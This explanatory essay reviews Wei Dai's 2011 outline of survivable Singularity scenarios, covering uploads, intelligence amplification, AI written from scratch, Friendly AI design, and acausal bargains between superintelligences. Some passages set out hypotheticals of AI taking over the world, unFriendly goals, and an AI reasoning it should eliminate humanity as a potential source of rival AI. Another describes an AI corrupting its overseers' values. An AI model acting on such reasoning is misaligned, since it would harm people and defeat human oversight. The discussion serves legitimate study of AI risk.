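# Wei Dai's outline of Singularity scenarios that are not completely disastrous

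## What the outline is and what question it asks

"Outline of possible Singularity scenarios (that are not completely disastrous)" is a one-page list that the programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai posted on the website LessWrong on 6 July 2011. It is a tree of the ways humanity, or at least its values, might survive the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Dai wrote it "mostly for my own future reference", apologised in case it was too cryptic, and invited readers to suggest missing scenarios. The post drew 40 comments, and Dai changed the tree in response to some of them.

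Dai had posted since April 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and its failures. Dai's main contribution there was updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before seeing any evidence. Outside LessWrong, Dai was best known for cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a 1995 release of Crypto++, a library of encryption code, and a 1998 proposal for a digital currency called b-money, which the Bitcoin white paper later cited.

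Two small organisations, the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, shaped much of the site's thinking about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading researcher, dates its creation to July 2000 in a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). It has since been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the writer recalls being embarrassed to mention the institute because the word "Singularity" set off "insanity alarms" in listeners. At FHI, several researchers worked on AI full or part time, according to *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that most of the discussion still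 took place outside universities, on internet forums and at the Singularity Institute's workshops.

### The vocabulary

Chalmers describes a loose sense of "Singularity", in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, and a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a sense in between, the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which a machine better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, and so on. Dai's tree needs a slightly wider meaning, because some of its paths begin with improved humans and no thinking machine. For Dai's purposes, the Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and begins to drive events.

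MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A Friendly AI (FAI) is a superintelligent AI built so that its goals reliably fit human values. An unFriendly AI (UFAI) is a superintelligent AI whose goals do not fit human values, though it need not be hostile. MIRI gives the example of a machine told to maximise human happiness. The easiest way to do this might be to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

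A singleton is a single decision-making power that no rival can challenge. FOOM means very fast self-improvement by an AI. The term is familiar from a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson that MIRI (2013) later published as a book. A local FOOM happens inside one project and leaves every other project behind.

### The four entries

At the top level the tree now has four entries:

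1. Uploading first. An upload is a human mind run as software, made by copying a brain's structure. The technique also goes by the name whole brain emulation (WBE).
2. IA first. IA is intelligence amplification: making humans smarter by genetic, pharmaceutical or electronic means.
3. Code first. "Code" is Dai's label for de novo AI, meaning AI designed as new software and not copied from a brain.
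4. Simultaneous or complementary development of IA and AI.

Entries 1 to 3 differ in which technology arrives first. "Code" is the broadest. Chalmers listed emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to human-level AI, and all but emulation would count as code in Dai's scheme.

Below the top level, the tree is less regular. The entries under uploading are things that might happen next. Those under IA are techniques, followed by the open question "What happens next? Upload or code?" Those under code are mostly separate questions about one project, such as who runs it, how secret it is, and whether its builders planned a good result or got an "emergent" non-catastrophe. The last term means an acceptable outcome that nobody designed the AI to produce. A single future would have an answer to each of these questions, so they are not alternative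 branches of the tree.

The outline's main divisions are routes, and end states appear only occasionally, at lower levels. Nine years earlier, in a mailing-list message titled *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, Dai (2002) sorted the possibilities by end state: a singleton, a "happy family" of superintelligences on perfectly friendly terms, violent competition, or competition in which violence brings no advantage. Dai added that no argument seen so far made any of these convincingly more likely than another.

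### What the commenters changed

Four entries are labeled "(Added)". Dai added two of them after a commenter pointed out that a world of competing uploads might not last, because a singleton could still form, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could still set off an intelligence explosion. Another addition, "stasis", is listed under the scenario in which uploads take over the world together. All three describe what could happen after uploads arrive, and they make the top-level labels somewhat less informative, since a future filed under "uploading first" may end with de novo AI in charge.

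The remaining addition is all of entry 4, which Dai added after a commenter objected that IA and machine intelligence are complements. The commenter argued that people already think with the help of machines and will hand over more and more of the work, so there will be no moment at which machines overtake augmented humans. On this view, a person with a robot army works much like a robot army, and the person eventually becomes a small burden on it. Dai replied with a rule based on the time at which pure machine intelligences exceed augmented humans in total intelligence, power or wealth. If the machines had to be well above today's human level to do so, IA came first. If not, uploading or code came first, depending on what the machines are. This did not persuade the commenter. Dai maintained that complementary technologies can still arrive at different times, but agreed that the "too close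 to call" case deserved its own category.

The rule works well enough for clear cases, such as genetic engineering producing a generation of geniuses before AI gets far. It works badly for the commenter's case, because applying it there requires somebody to divide wealth and power between people and the machines they own.

A commenter suggested a fifth path that did not make it into the tree, in which humanity scatters through space at near light speed before the Singularity. Whatever then happened on Earth, or aboard some of the ships, would never wipe out the whole diaspora. Unlike the other paths, this one is a form of insurance that would work whichever technology came first. It would require people to build such ships before anyone built a greater-than-human intelligence, and then keep going. A ship at 99% of light speed with a ten-year start would stay ahead of a pursuer moving at almost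 light speed for about a thousand years, but it would lose that lead if it stopped to settle. Dai was listing scenarios of "non-negligible probability", and he may have thought this one too unlikely to include.

### Looking back from survival

Dai describes the exercise in terms of quantum mechanics. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that measurement is not a special process and that all possible outcomes in some way occur. The philosophers Blackshaw and Franklin explain that the modern version of this view posits a branching multiverse. Dai imagines looking ahead along our own branch, keeping only the offshoots where people, their values, or moral values more generally still exist in some form after the Singularity, and then tracing each one back in time to see how it happened. The tree lists the histories one would find.

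Intelligence analysts use a similar technique called "what if" analysis. As Huber (2025) describes it, the analyst assumes that an event has occurred and works back through the steps that led to it, which draws attention to those steps rather than to the consequences. Huber applies it to a single unlikely attack, whereas Dai applies it to survival, which could come about in many ways.

The bar for survival is low. A future in which biological humans die out but something else carries on their values passes, and so does one in which humans live on in a corner of a world that others run. A good outcome and a barely tolerable one count the same. (One commenter thought even this too generous and said that any Singularity scenario would be disastrous.)

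Dai separates this look-back question from the question "In what direction should we try to nudge the future?" That question concerns Singularity strategy, meaning which path to superintelligence to promote, delay or prepare for. Dai thought it should logically come second and took it up in a follow-up post a week later.

The two questions can have quite different answers. The invented numbers below illustrate this; Dai gives none. Suppose only two paths exist.

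| What comes first | Chance that it does | Chance of survival if it does | Chance of both | Share of surviving futures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 64% |
| Uploads | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 36% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule to multiply the chance of each path by the chance of survival on that path, then divide by the total chance of survival, which is 0.14 here. Someone looking back from a surviving future would most likely find that code came first, even though uploads are five times safer, because code was so much more likely to come first to begin with.

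Despite that 64%, promoting code would lower the chance of survival. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from code to uploads raises total survival from 14% to 18%. But promoting uploads isn't necessarily the best plan either. Raising the chance of survival on the code path from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the total to 23%, because most futures take that path. Choosing between these plans requires knowing what resources each would take and whether anyone could carry it out, and we can't learn either by looking back.

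The 64% is also sensitive to the assumed chance that code comes first. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an FHI poll of participants at a January 2011 conference, which asked what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like. Of the 32 who answered, 8 thought something extremely close to biology most likely, in effect an emulated brain. Another 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial one. Counting both groups of 12 as "code" gives a split of 75% code to 25% uploads. Vote shares are not probabilities, and Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the poll with a large grain of salt. But if the table uses that split and keeps the same invented survival rates, uploads account for 62.5% of surviving futures. With those rates, uploads are the majority whenever the chance that code comes first is below five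 in six.

The two questions also differ in a subtler way. Uploads might come first mainly in worlds where AI turned out to be very hard, or where governments were unusually careful, and those features could be what makes survival likely there. Rushing uploads in our world would not produce those features. A commenter on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 LessWrong series that opens with Dai's nudge question, used the standard notation for this distinction, writing of the probability of an outcome given "do(...)", which denotes an action someone takes rather than a condition someone observes. A strategist needs the probability given an action, but the 0.5 in the table is conditional on an observation.

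### Do the forecasts already include our efforts?

One commenter objected to the outline's thought experiment. The commenter wrote that future Everett branches represent what will happen despite our best efforts, whereas Dai had listed outcomes that seem probable assuming that nobody tries to avoid any of them, or that those who try will probably fail.

This is right as a point about Dai's wording. The future branches of our world contain everything people do between now and then, including what they do after reading lists like this one. In the invented example, if readers see that uploads are safer and double the chance that uploads come first, to 0.2, code's share of surviving futures drops from 64% to 44%. The original forecast would be wrong because people acted on it, so "list first, choose later" does not fully separate the two steps.

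How much this objection matters depends on how much influence people have. If their efforts change the odds by a percentage point or two, the look-back answer barely changes. The objection also concerns the scenarios' probabilities, and it would be much more serious if Dai had assigned any. A scenario would drop out of the outline only if people's efforts made its probability negligible, and a few hundred forum readers in 2011 seem unlikely to have done that.

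### What Dai left out

There is a reasonable defence for leaving out percentages. In the 2012 thread, Stuart Armstrong, then at FHI, discussed how hard a "takeoff" (the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence) would be. Armstrong said there was little useful data and that scenario planning was a better tool than probability estimates. But "non-negligible probability" is also a probability judgement, and Dai never gives a threshold for it. *60+ Possible Futures*, a later list of the same general kind, does give one, since its compiler offers to add any scenario with at least a 0.01% chance of happening.

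Dai gives no dates either, although "first" depends on them. In the FHI poll, participants' median estimates for human-level machine intelligence were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. Brain scanning, genetic enhancement and AI research could finish in almost any order over a range that wide.

The largest omission is any branch in which people stop AI. The idea was in circulation. Chalmers listed "active prevention" among the things that could keep a singularity from happening, along with disasters and disinclination, and MIRI mentions a stable global totalitarianism that blocks the necessary technology. *60+ Possible Futures* puts futures in which humanity prevents AGI at the very top. Dai's question rules them out, since a world that never has a Singularity cannot survive past one. The omission is consistent with that question, but it leaves the tree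 incomplete for anyone who moves on to the nudge question, because refusing to build AI is one of the available directions. Dai comes nearest in the added entry for stasis, where the halt happens only after uploads have taken over the world.

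## The paths through uploaded and enhanced humans

The main attraction of the first two entries in Dai's tree is that uploading or enhancing a person starts with a mind that already has human values. The task is to avoid losing those values, rather than to get them into an AI written from scratch.

Uploading might also be possible before anyone understands intelligence. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. Engineers would need a good enough model of each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, and a scan of one person's brain that records every unit's state and connections. A computer running all the units together should then behave as the original brain did.

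### Uploads that take control

Dai lists two ways for uploads to rule without rivals. In one, some uploads become superintelligent by modifying themselves or building a Friendly AI, and then take over the world. In the other, they take over first, as a superorganism of many copies acting as one, and then improve themselves at their own pace or stop changing.

The order matters because self-modification is the step most likely to damage a mind's values. Uploading a brain doesn't reveal how it works, so uploads who edit their own minds would rely largely on trial and error. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected most such alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, though a few might make them more productive. Restoring a saved copy would easily undo obvious damage. But a change that raised intelligence and slightly shifted what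 the person cares about would be much harder to notice, especially under pressure from competitors.

Uploads who build a Friendly AI avoid that risk but face the central problem of entry 3, with the advantage of thinking faster. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon took the similar view that emulation may help people build safe AI but is not a stable resting point. Even if all this goes well, the surviving values may be those of the few people who uploaded first.

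If uploads take over before improving themselves, they no longer face time pressure. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. In practice, this means they accept being deleted. The group saves an upload at its most rested and alert, copies it for each short task, deletes the copy when the task is done, and gives the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour.

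Resets also keep loyalties fixed. Examiners can test a saved copy in staged situations until they trust its motives, then staff an army or a police force with copies of it, replacing each one before experience changes its values, but this preserves mistakes too. Shulman notes that such a police force could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism, and Dai's "stasis" entry could cover either.

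Shulman also gives a reason to expect superorganisms to win wars. Suppose a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would not strike, but a superorganism could accept the loss because it could soon copy its dead members onto new hardware.

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* disputes most of this. Hanson observes that organisms and teams share values closely while species and nations do not, which suggests that sharing values gets harder at large scales. Copies that do different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind, so a superorganism that keeps returning to a single saved version would innovate less. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade would supply most of the coordination more efficiently. For example, an upload could agree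 before its creation to end its life when it can no longer pay for its hardware. On this view, emulation would at most make organisations somewhat larger than today's.

Hanson's point about learning is strong for research and business, where a mind that never updates soon falls behind, but weaker for guards and inspectors, whose work changes slowly. It is therefore a good reason to doubt that superorganisms would conquer an open market, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government already in the lead could use a superorganism to stay in power.

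### Competing uploads

If nobody takes control early, the economics of copying determine what happens. Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. If she is willing to copy herself as long as each copy can earn enough to find life worth living, she or others like her will keep copying until wages for contract lawyers fall to the lowest level any such upload will accept. The same then happens in other trades. After many rounds of copying, most uploads descend from the few people who value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson also expects selection to remove spending on "frills" that don't raise long-run productivity. Human values could disappear this way even if nobody makes an identifiable mistake.

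Biological humans would depend on what they own, because their wages would collapse. Total wealth would rise, so people with shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and still get richer. People with nothing but their labour would need a share of a tax on uploads. Hanson doubts that uploads would seize human property, because they would then have to worry about which group came next. He argues that short people don't rise up and kill tall people for much the same reason. This argument seems reasonable for uploads who live and trade among humans, and Hanson warns against segregating them.

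Hanson later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. The Slate Star Codex post *Book Review: Age of Em* raised the worry that employers would edit uploads to remove distraction and sexuality, and might control the reward centres of their workers' brains. The end point would be an economy that keeps growing though nobody in it enjoys anything. Hanson's 1994 essay gives this worry some support. In it, he expected investors to seek out people with extreme and pliable values, and expected someone to use drug-like modifications or even torture if they worked, though he suspected that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary.

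Dai gives this branch three endings. Shulman describes how uploads might reach a singleton by agreement. Rival superorganisms would form joint inspection teams with copies from every side, limit the teams to short public messages, and regularly reset them so that no inspector could take secrets back to its own side. Uploads would have a strong motive to agree because a singleton would free them from competition, but by then competition might have changed their values.

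An AI intelligence explosion would turn this scenario into entry 3. Hanson expected the upload era to end when human-level AI became affordable or when people learned to redesign brains. According to the Slate Star Codex review, he later estimated that the era would last only a year or two by the calendar, although fast uploads would experience millennia. If so, "no singleton" describes a temporary period, and whether human values survive depends on what comes after it.

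### Where brain emulation stands

These scenarios all assume that an upload thinks as the original person did and for the same reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one.

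Researchers are still working on very small brains. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*. Videos soon appeared of virtual "flies" playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explained that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strengths or delays. The Beat Saber video's creator said the model was overtrained on one track.

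Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first complete map, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, or about $86 billion for a human brain. Much depends on automating proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and a further $7–21 billion for humans to proofread.

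The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish, and puts a human emulation a few decades away. This is close to Bostrom's view in 2014. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he thought the necessary technologies were attainable very roughly by mid-century. Emulation seems roughly on schedule, but AI has progressed much faster.

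*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), whose writer used Claude for many of the estimates, identifies two further problems. Most current models hold the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form memories. If the rules for changing those connections were slightly wrong, the upload might be recognisably similar to the original but have a different personality, as can happen with long-term drug use. That would be a serious failure for Dai's purposes, since the upload's values could start to drift on the first day.

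The other problem is hardware. The same assessment estimates that one upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class. At its central figure of 20,000, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 uploads. Even at $1 per chip per hour, each upload would cost $20,000 an hour. The first uploads would therefore be too expensive to replace most lawyers, and Hanson's wage collapse would require far cheaper computing.

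### Ten thousand von Neumanns

The IA branch opens with "Clone a million von Neumanns", after John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Dai developed the idea in a 2012 post, *Modest Superintelligences*, as a plan that would work even if an intelligence explosion proved impossible. A government would raise clones to work together from birth. They would develop brain emulation and run 10 billion uploads of von Neumann at ten times human speed, organised along the lines of Shulman's superorganisms. The outline asks what enhanced people would do next, and Dai's answer in this case was that they would turn to uploading. The clones were meant to get so far ahead that nobody could start the competition Hanson describes.

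The post gives a total of $100 billion for 100,000 clones at $10 million each, but that sum would pay for only 10,000, the number Dai uses in the comments. Dai also put the cost at 0.25% of annual world product, which implies a world product of $40 trillion. World product in 2012 was about $75 trillion at market exchange rates, so $100 billion was closer to 0.13% of it, and 100,000 clones would have cost 1.3%. Either amount is affordable when spread over the twenty years it takes to raise a child.

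A more damaging objection is regression to the mean. One commenter wrote that if von Neumann was one in a billion and intelligence is 50% genetic, his clones would be only 1 in 500. We can check this by assuming that talent is normally distributed and that heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genes. One in a billion is about 6 standard deviations above average. Some of that was probably luck in upbringing and development, which a clone doesn't inherit, so a clone's expected score is 6 standard deviations times the heritability.

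| Heritability | Average clone, in standard deviations | How rare that level is | People at that level in 2012 | Expected clones, out of 10,000, who match von Neumann |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 9 million | 3 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1 in 1.3 million | 5,500 | 230 |

The commenter was roughly right about the 50% case. The plan makes little sense there, because a government could hire from millions of people as able as the average clone. At 80%, the clones would roughly double the number of people at their level. Dai replied to the objection that $10 million buys an excellent upbringing. That helps, but another commenter pointed out that in twin studies, influences that siblings don't share, including chance in development, explain more of the variation than the household does. Others thought the calculation was too pessimistic because von Neumann came from a gifted family,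 and clones should regress towards that family's average.

Reproductive cloning was also unsafe. A commenter expected large numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success, which would raise the cost and put off both parents and voters. Others doubted that anyone could reliably raise children to serve a single goal, and one found the plan totalitarian. One commenter suggested raising extra candidates and keeping those who turned out to be motivated, and Dai argued that clones with the same upbringing would share values and coordinate well. That raises a further problem, which another commenter spotted: the clones might decide to shape the future around their own values and ignore everyone else's. (Someone replied that this might not be worse.)

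Several people suggested hiring brilliant adults instead of raising clones. Dai guessed that 10,000 copies of the most able person would achieve far more than the 10,000 most able people, but was willing to settle for the latter, calling it "MSI-0.9". Hiring would also have been faster, since clones born in 2013 would be only 13 years old in late 2026.

### Slower kinds of enhancement

Dai expected gradual genetic enhancement to come through the market, as parents chose among embryos. A commenter on *Modest Superintelligences* estimated that if a couple picks the best of six embryos using a perfect genetic test, the child gains about 8 to 12 IQ points. The arithmetic is sound. The best of six is on average about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, but siblings differ genetically by only about 70% as much as unrelated people do, and genes account for only part of the variation in IQ.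 Real tests capture only a fraction of the genetic differences, so the gain is correspondingly smaller.

In the 2011 thread, a commenter predicted that the first children born through such selection would be grown up within 30 years, by 2041. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics began offering couples a service that compares embryos on traits including predicted intelligence. Its first customers' children will turn 18 around 2044, about three years after the predicted date. The same commenter expected stem cells to yield usable eggs and sperm within a decade, which would let parents choose among far more embryos, but this had not happened by 2021. Without eggs and sperm from stem cells, selection produces somewhat brighter children a generation later, and getting anywhere near von Neumann's intelligence would take many generations.

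Drugs look even less promising. A commenter thought they might improve alertness or stamina but would do little for productivity, and noted that people had been waiting for a pharmaceutical revolution since the 1960s. Neuralink first implanted its brain-computer interface in a person in January 2024, and its early users were people with paralysis who used it to control computers. Raising a healthy person's intelligence is a different task from restoring a lost ability, and no implant had done it by 2025.

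### Rivals or complements

Dai added entry 4 because a commenter objected to treating IA and AI as rivals, partly on the grounds that the biological methods were weak. The commenter dismissed genetic engineering as too slow and considered education promising but already here, so it made little sense to ask whether it would come "first". They expected the enhancement that mattered to come from machines that filter what people perceive and carry out their actions.

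Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that human intelligence still matters as long as removing the people would cut output by a substantial fraction. This test is more workable than Dai's comparison of total intelligence, power or wealth, because nobody has to decide whether a machine's wealth belongs to its owner. Under this test, entry 4 describes the world as long as people working with AI clearly outproduce AI alone, and stops applying once they don't, even if humans still own everything.

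Another commenter proposed prolonging the partnership by gradually merging person and machine. Engineers would build machines out of brain-like material, give them no goals of their own, and connect them to a person's dopamine system, which helps govern motivation. They would widen the connection step by step, and the person would use the machine much as people use their motor cortex, without needing to know how it works. This might eventually lead to a full upload. A second commenter thought the only true IA Singularity was this sort of merger, in which the software part of the mind would outgrow the biological part until people could remove the latter without losing much of value.

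The clear advantage of merging over the other paths is that a living person supplies the goals throughout. But a link to the dopamine system could let whoever controls the machine change what the person wants, which is the reviewer's worry about uploads and their employers. Merging also requires a much better connection to the brain than existing implants provide, while the machines themselves are improving without one.

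## The paths through AI written from scratch

Dai's entry for code lists four separate choices about the project that builds the AI. Each scenario on this branch combines one option from every row of the table.

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Scale of the project | International, national, large corporation, small organisation |
| Secrecy | A spectrum from totally open to totally secret |
| Source of the acceptable outcome | Planned: values written by hand, a procedure for finding values, or an AI that does philosophy. Emergent: objective morality, convergent evolution of values, acausal game theory, or standard game theory |
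| Rivalry | Competition between projects, or a local FOOM |

Counting only the two ends of the secrecy spectrum, there are 4 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 112 combinations. Many are implausible because one choice limits another. For example, "standard game theory", Hanson's idea that competing AIs would respect human property, requires several AIs of comparable strength. A local FOOM leaves one AI with no peers, so the 8 combinations that pair the two make little sense. Openness also fits badly with a local FOOM, since rivals could copy each advance from a totally open project.

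### Planning a good outcome

Dai's 2013 post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* examines an approach Dai calls "normative", in which the builders write out by hand what the AI should value and how it should make decisions. An AI that is going to control the universe needs a full moral philosophy, which depends in turn on answers about consciousness and metaphysics. It also needs the right decision theory and epistemology, or it could go on making the same mistakes forever. Its builders would have to foresee every philosophical problem it might face. Some are easy to foresee, such as whether an AI told to protect people should count two identical uploads as one person or two, but Dai was more worried about the problems nobody has thought of.

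The "meta-ethical" approach gives the AI a procedure for finding the right values. Dai's example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, then act where those wishes agree. The builders don't need to know the result, but they must decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and what to do when they conflict.

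These decisions could affect how much of the universe humans fill. A commenter on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* wanted to leave most of it untouched, partly to avoid imposing human plans on aliens. Dai doubted that enough people felt strongly enough about this for CEV to give up colonising space, and suggested that the AI might bypass solar systems with intelligent life as a compromise. The outcome would then depend on how the procedure weighed a mild preference held by many people against a strong one held by a few.

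The "meta-philosophical" approach is to program the AI to do philosophy and let it solve these problems itself. By 2013 Dai had divided this approach into "black-box" and "white-box" designs. A black-box design uses the minds of human philosophers, without its builders understanding what philosophers do. A white-box design requires its builders to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm.

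Dai considered black-box designs risky because it is hard to test something you don't understand. The AI would also need superhuman power before it could run its philosophers, so nobody could test the whole system safely, and the AI might cause a disaster before it got its first answer. A commenter proposed building the parts separately. Engineers would first develop uploading and test a team of uploaded researchers in the usual ways, then give the AI the goal of doing whatever the team eventually concluded. The AI could protect the researchers while they worked, even without knowing what they would conclude.

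Dai thought crude emulations or brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before faithful uploads, so a Friendly AI that waited for uploads would come too late. Brain emulation has progressed slowly since then, which supports this objection.

Dai thought white-box designs might be the most promising. So few people had tried to work out what philosophy is that there was no strong evidence the task was superhumanly difficult. But there was also no visible progress, and Dai was not optimistic.

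Another option is to build a "corrigible" AI, one that accepts correction from its overseers, and solve the philosophical problems later with its help. In the comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was most optimistic about this approach. Dai replied that such an AI might accidentally corrupt its overseers' values, even through the questions it asked them. Working out how to do philosophy is also a philosophical problem, and Dai argued that if people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, AI probably won't be able to help much.

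Shah saw no argument for that last claim. He thought AI might have more room to improve in philosophy than in technology because humans are only just capable of philosophy, though he called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. So far AI has advanced fastest in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Philosophy has no comparable test, which is some evidence for Dai's side. Forethought's *Could AI Help Solve Philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses the same worry, that the wisdom of leading AIs will lag dangerously behind their technical abilities.

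In the 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reported making little progress on the problem and said that almost nobody else was working on it. One acquaintance expected an aligned AI to achieve uploading quickly and leave the philosophy to the uploads. Another had an idea that they were fairly sure would work, but was too busy to write it up. A commenter doubted that there is any single correct way to do philosophy. Dai agreed that this was possible, but it would not make the builders' job much easier, because they would still have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the work to a more intelligent machine.

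### Survival without a plan

Dai lists four "emergent" routes.

Objective morality would save us only if moral truths exist, a superintelligence that discovers them acts on them, and they support preserving humans or human values. The second condition is the least secure, because a superintelligence could know what is right and not act on it, just as a con artist may understand that fraud is wrong. Dai raised a similar hope in the 2013 post, that any superintelligence might naturally become philosophical, but saw no way to be confident of this in advance.

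AIs that face the same problems as humans might come to care about similar things, much as sharks and dolphins developed similar bodies through convergent evolution because they faced similar problems. In the LessWrong discussion *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on decision theory there, questioned this idea. He argued that human values are too complex to resemble any structure that happens to form inside an AI, so an AI will lack them unless somebody builds them in. Nesov thought even a small mismatch might make the future worthless, though he allowed that an AI whose values included sympathy for others might be an exception.

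Two years after Dai posted the outline, a commenter asked whether Dai really gave objective morality or convergent values a non-negligible probability. The commenter would be "beyond shocked" if either turned out to be true, and had trouble imagining AIs that reproduce and vary. AIs that copy and modify themselves would reproduce and vary, but competition between them would favour whatever helps an AI compete. That might well include norms of fair dealing between AIs that can retaliate against each other, but there is no obvious reason for it to include concern for humans who can't retaliate.

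### Bargains with unseen minds

Acausal game theory studies agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other but can predict each other's decisions. On this route, a superintelligence spares other beings because it expects superintelligences it has never met to keep the same bargain. When a commenter asked about the idea, Dai said it was not original and credited comments by Shulman and Nesov. Dai also said Gary Drescher had described in conversation a different way acausal considerations might lead AIs to treat us ethically, and later added a page reference to Drescher's book.

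Another commenter compared the route to Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which Alexander reposted in 2017. A newly built AI reasons that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that an older one could easily destroy it. It simulates the oldest one to negotiate a surrender. The simulated AI explains that it had the same fear when it woke, because it couldn't know it was first. Both do better if the stronger AI protects the weaker one's values, provided the weaker one would have done the same in its place. With two AIs, each gives up a 50% chance of annihilation for near-certain survival, but has to share the universe.

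The older AI also threatens to destroy any AI that would not have spared the civilisation that was going to build the older one. The new AI therefore agrees to leave inhabited planets alone, and this part of the bargain would protect humans from alien AIs.

It is less clear whether the bargain would protect humans from their own AI. A commenter on Dai's outline noted that the first superintelligence on a planet knows that no rival from that planet came before it, so the bargain gives it no reason to spare its makers. Another replied that a well-programmed AI should keep any promise it would have made before learning that it was first. But almost anything an AI does will prevent some possible mind from existing, so it can't keep such a promise to all of them. The second commenter thought it would favour the more likely and more useful trading partners, which might not include humans.

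Some AIs might also refuse to take part. One commenter reasoned that if such an AI already exists, a new AI has no defence against it. If it doesn't exist yet, the new AI should stop anyone from creating it by eliminating every other potential source of AI, including us. Another commenter thought this might be right, since it is very unlikely that every civilisation will build AI capable of understanding acausal reasoning. I think the argument only works if AIs that keep the bargain are too rare or too weak to make attacking civilisations more dangerous than tolerating an occasional hold-out.

 

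The 2010 thread also covered trade between possible worlds. Shulman cited a scheme by Rolf Nelson in which an unFriendly AI gives humans a small share of its world. In exchange, the Friendly AI that people might have built if history had gone differently would have given a share of its own world to the unFriendly AI's goals.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the unFriendly AI had a 90% chance of coming into existence and the Friendly AI had 10%. If the unFriendly AI gives humans 1% of its world, it loses 0.9% of a world on average, so the Friendly AI must offer more than 9% of its own world in return. No such trade can benefit both sides if both value resources in proportion to their quantity. It can work if the first 1% of a world is worth far more to humans than the last 9% of a whole world. Shulman thought a small slice might be enough, and asked whether 100% of the reachable universe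 is a hundred times better than 1%. Dai thought it was, because a Friendly AI with more resources would have more to trade with.

Dai also asked how trading partners could find each other among so many possible worlds. Nesov first answered that an agent could deal with them in bulk, much as people act on an uncertain future without identifying each outcome. He later withdrew this analogy. He still considered such trade possible in theory, but no longer thought it was probably feasible.

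Bostrom (2024) discusses a related idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. If powerful beings elsewhere have settled on shared norms, people may have both moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that follows them.

### Property and trade

The standard game theory route doesn't depend on unseen partners. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compared living among vastly superior AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer and needn't care much what the locals value, as long as the locals respect their property. Hanson expected people to live comfortably on their savings if AIs keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argued that paying younger generations by contract to preserve specific loyalties would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AI values will never go wrong.

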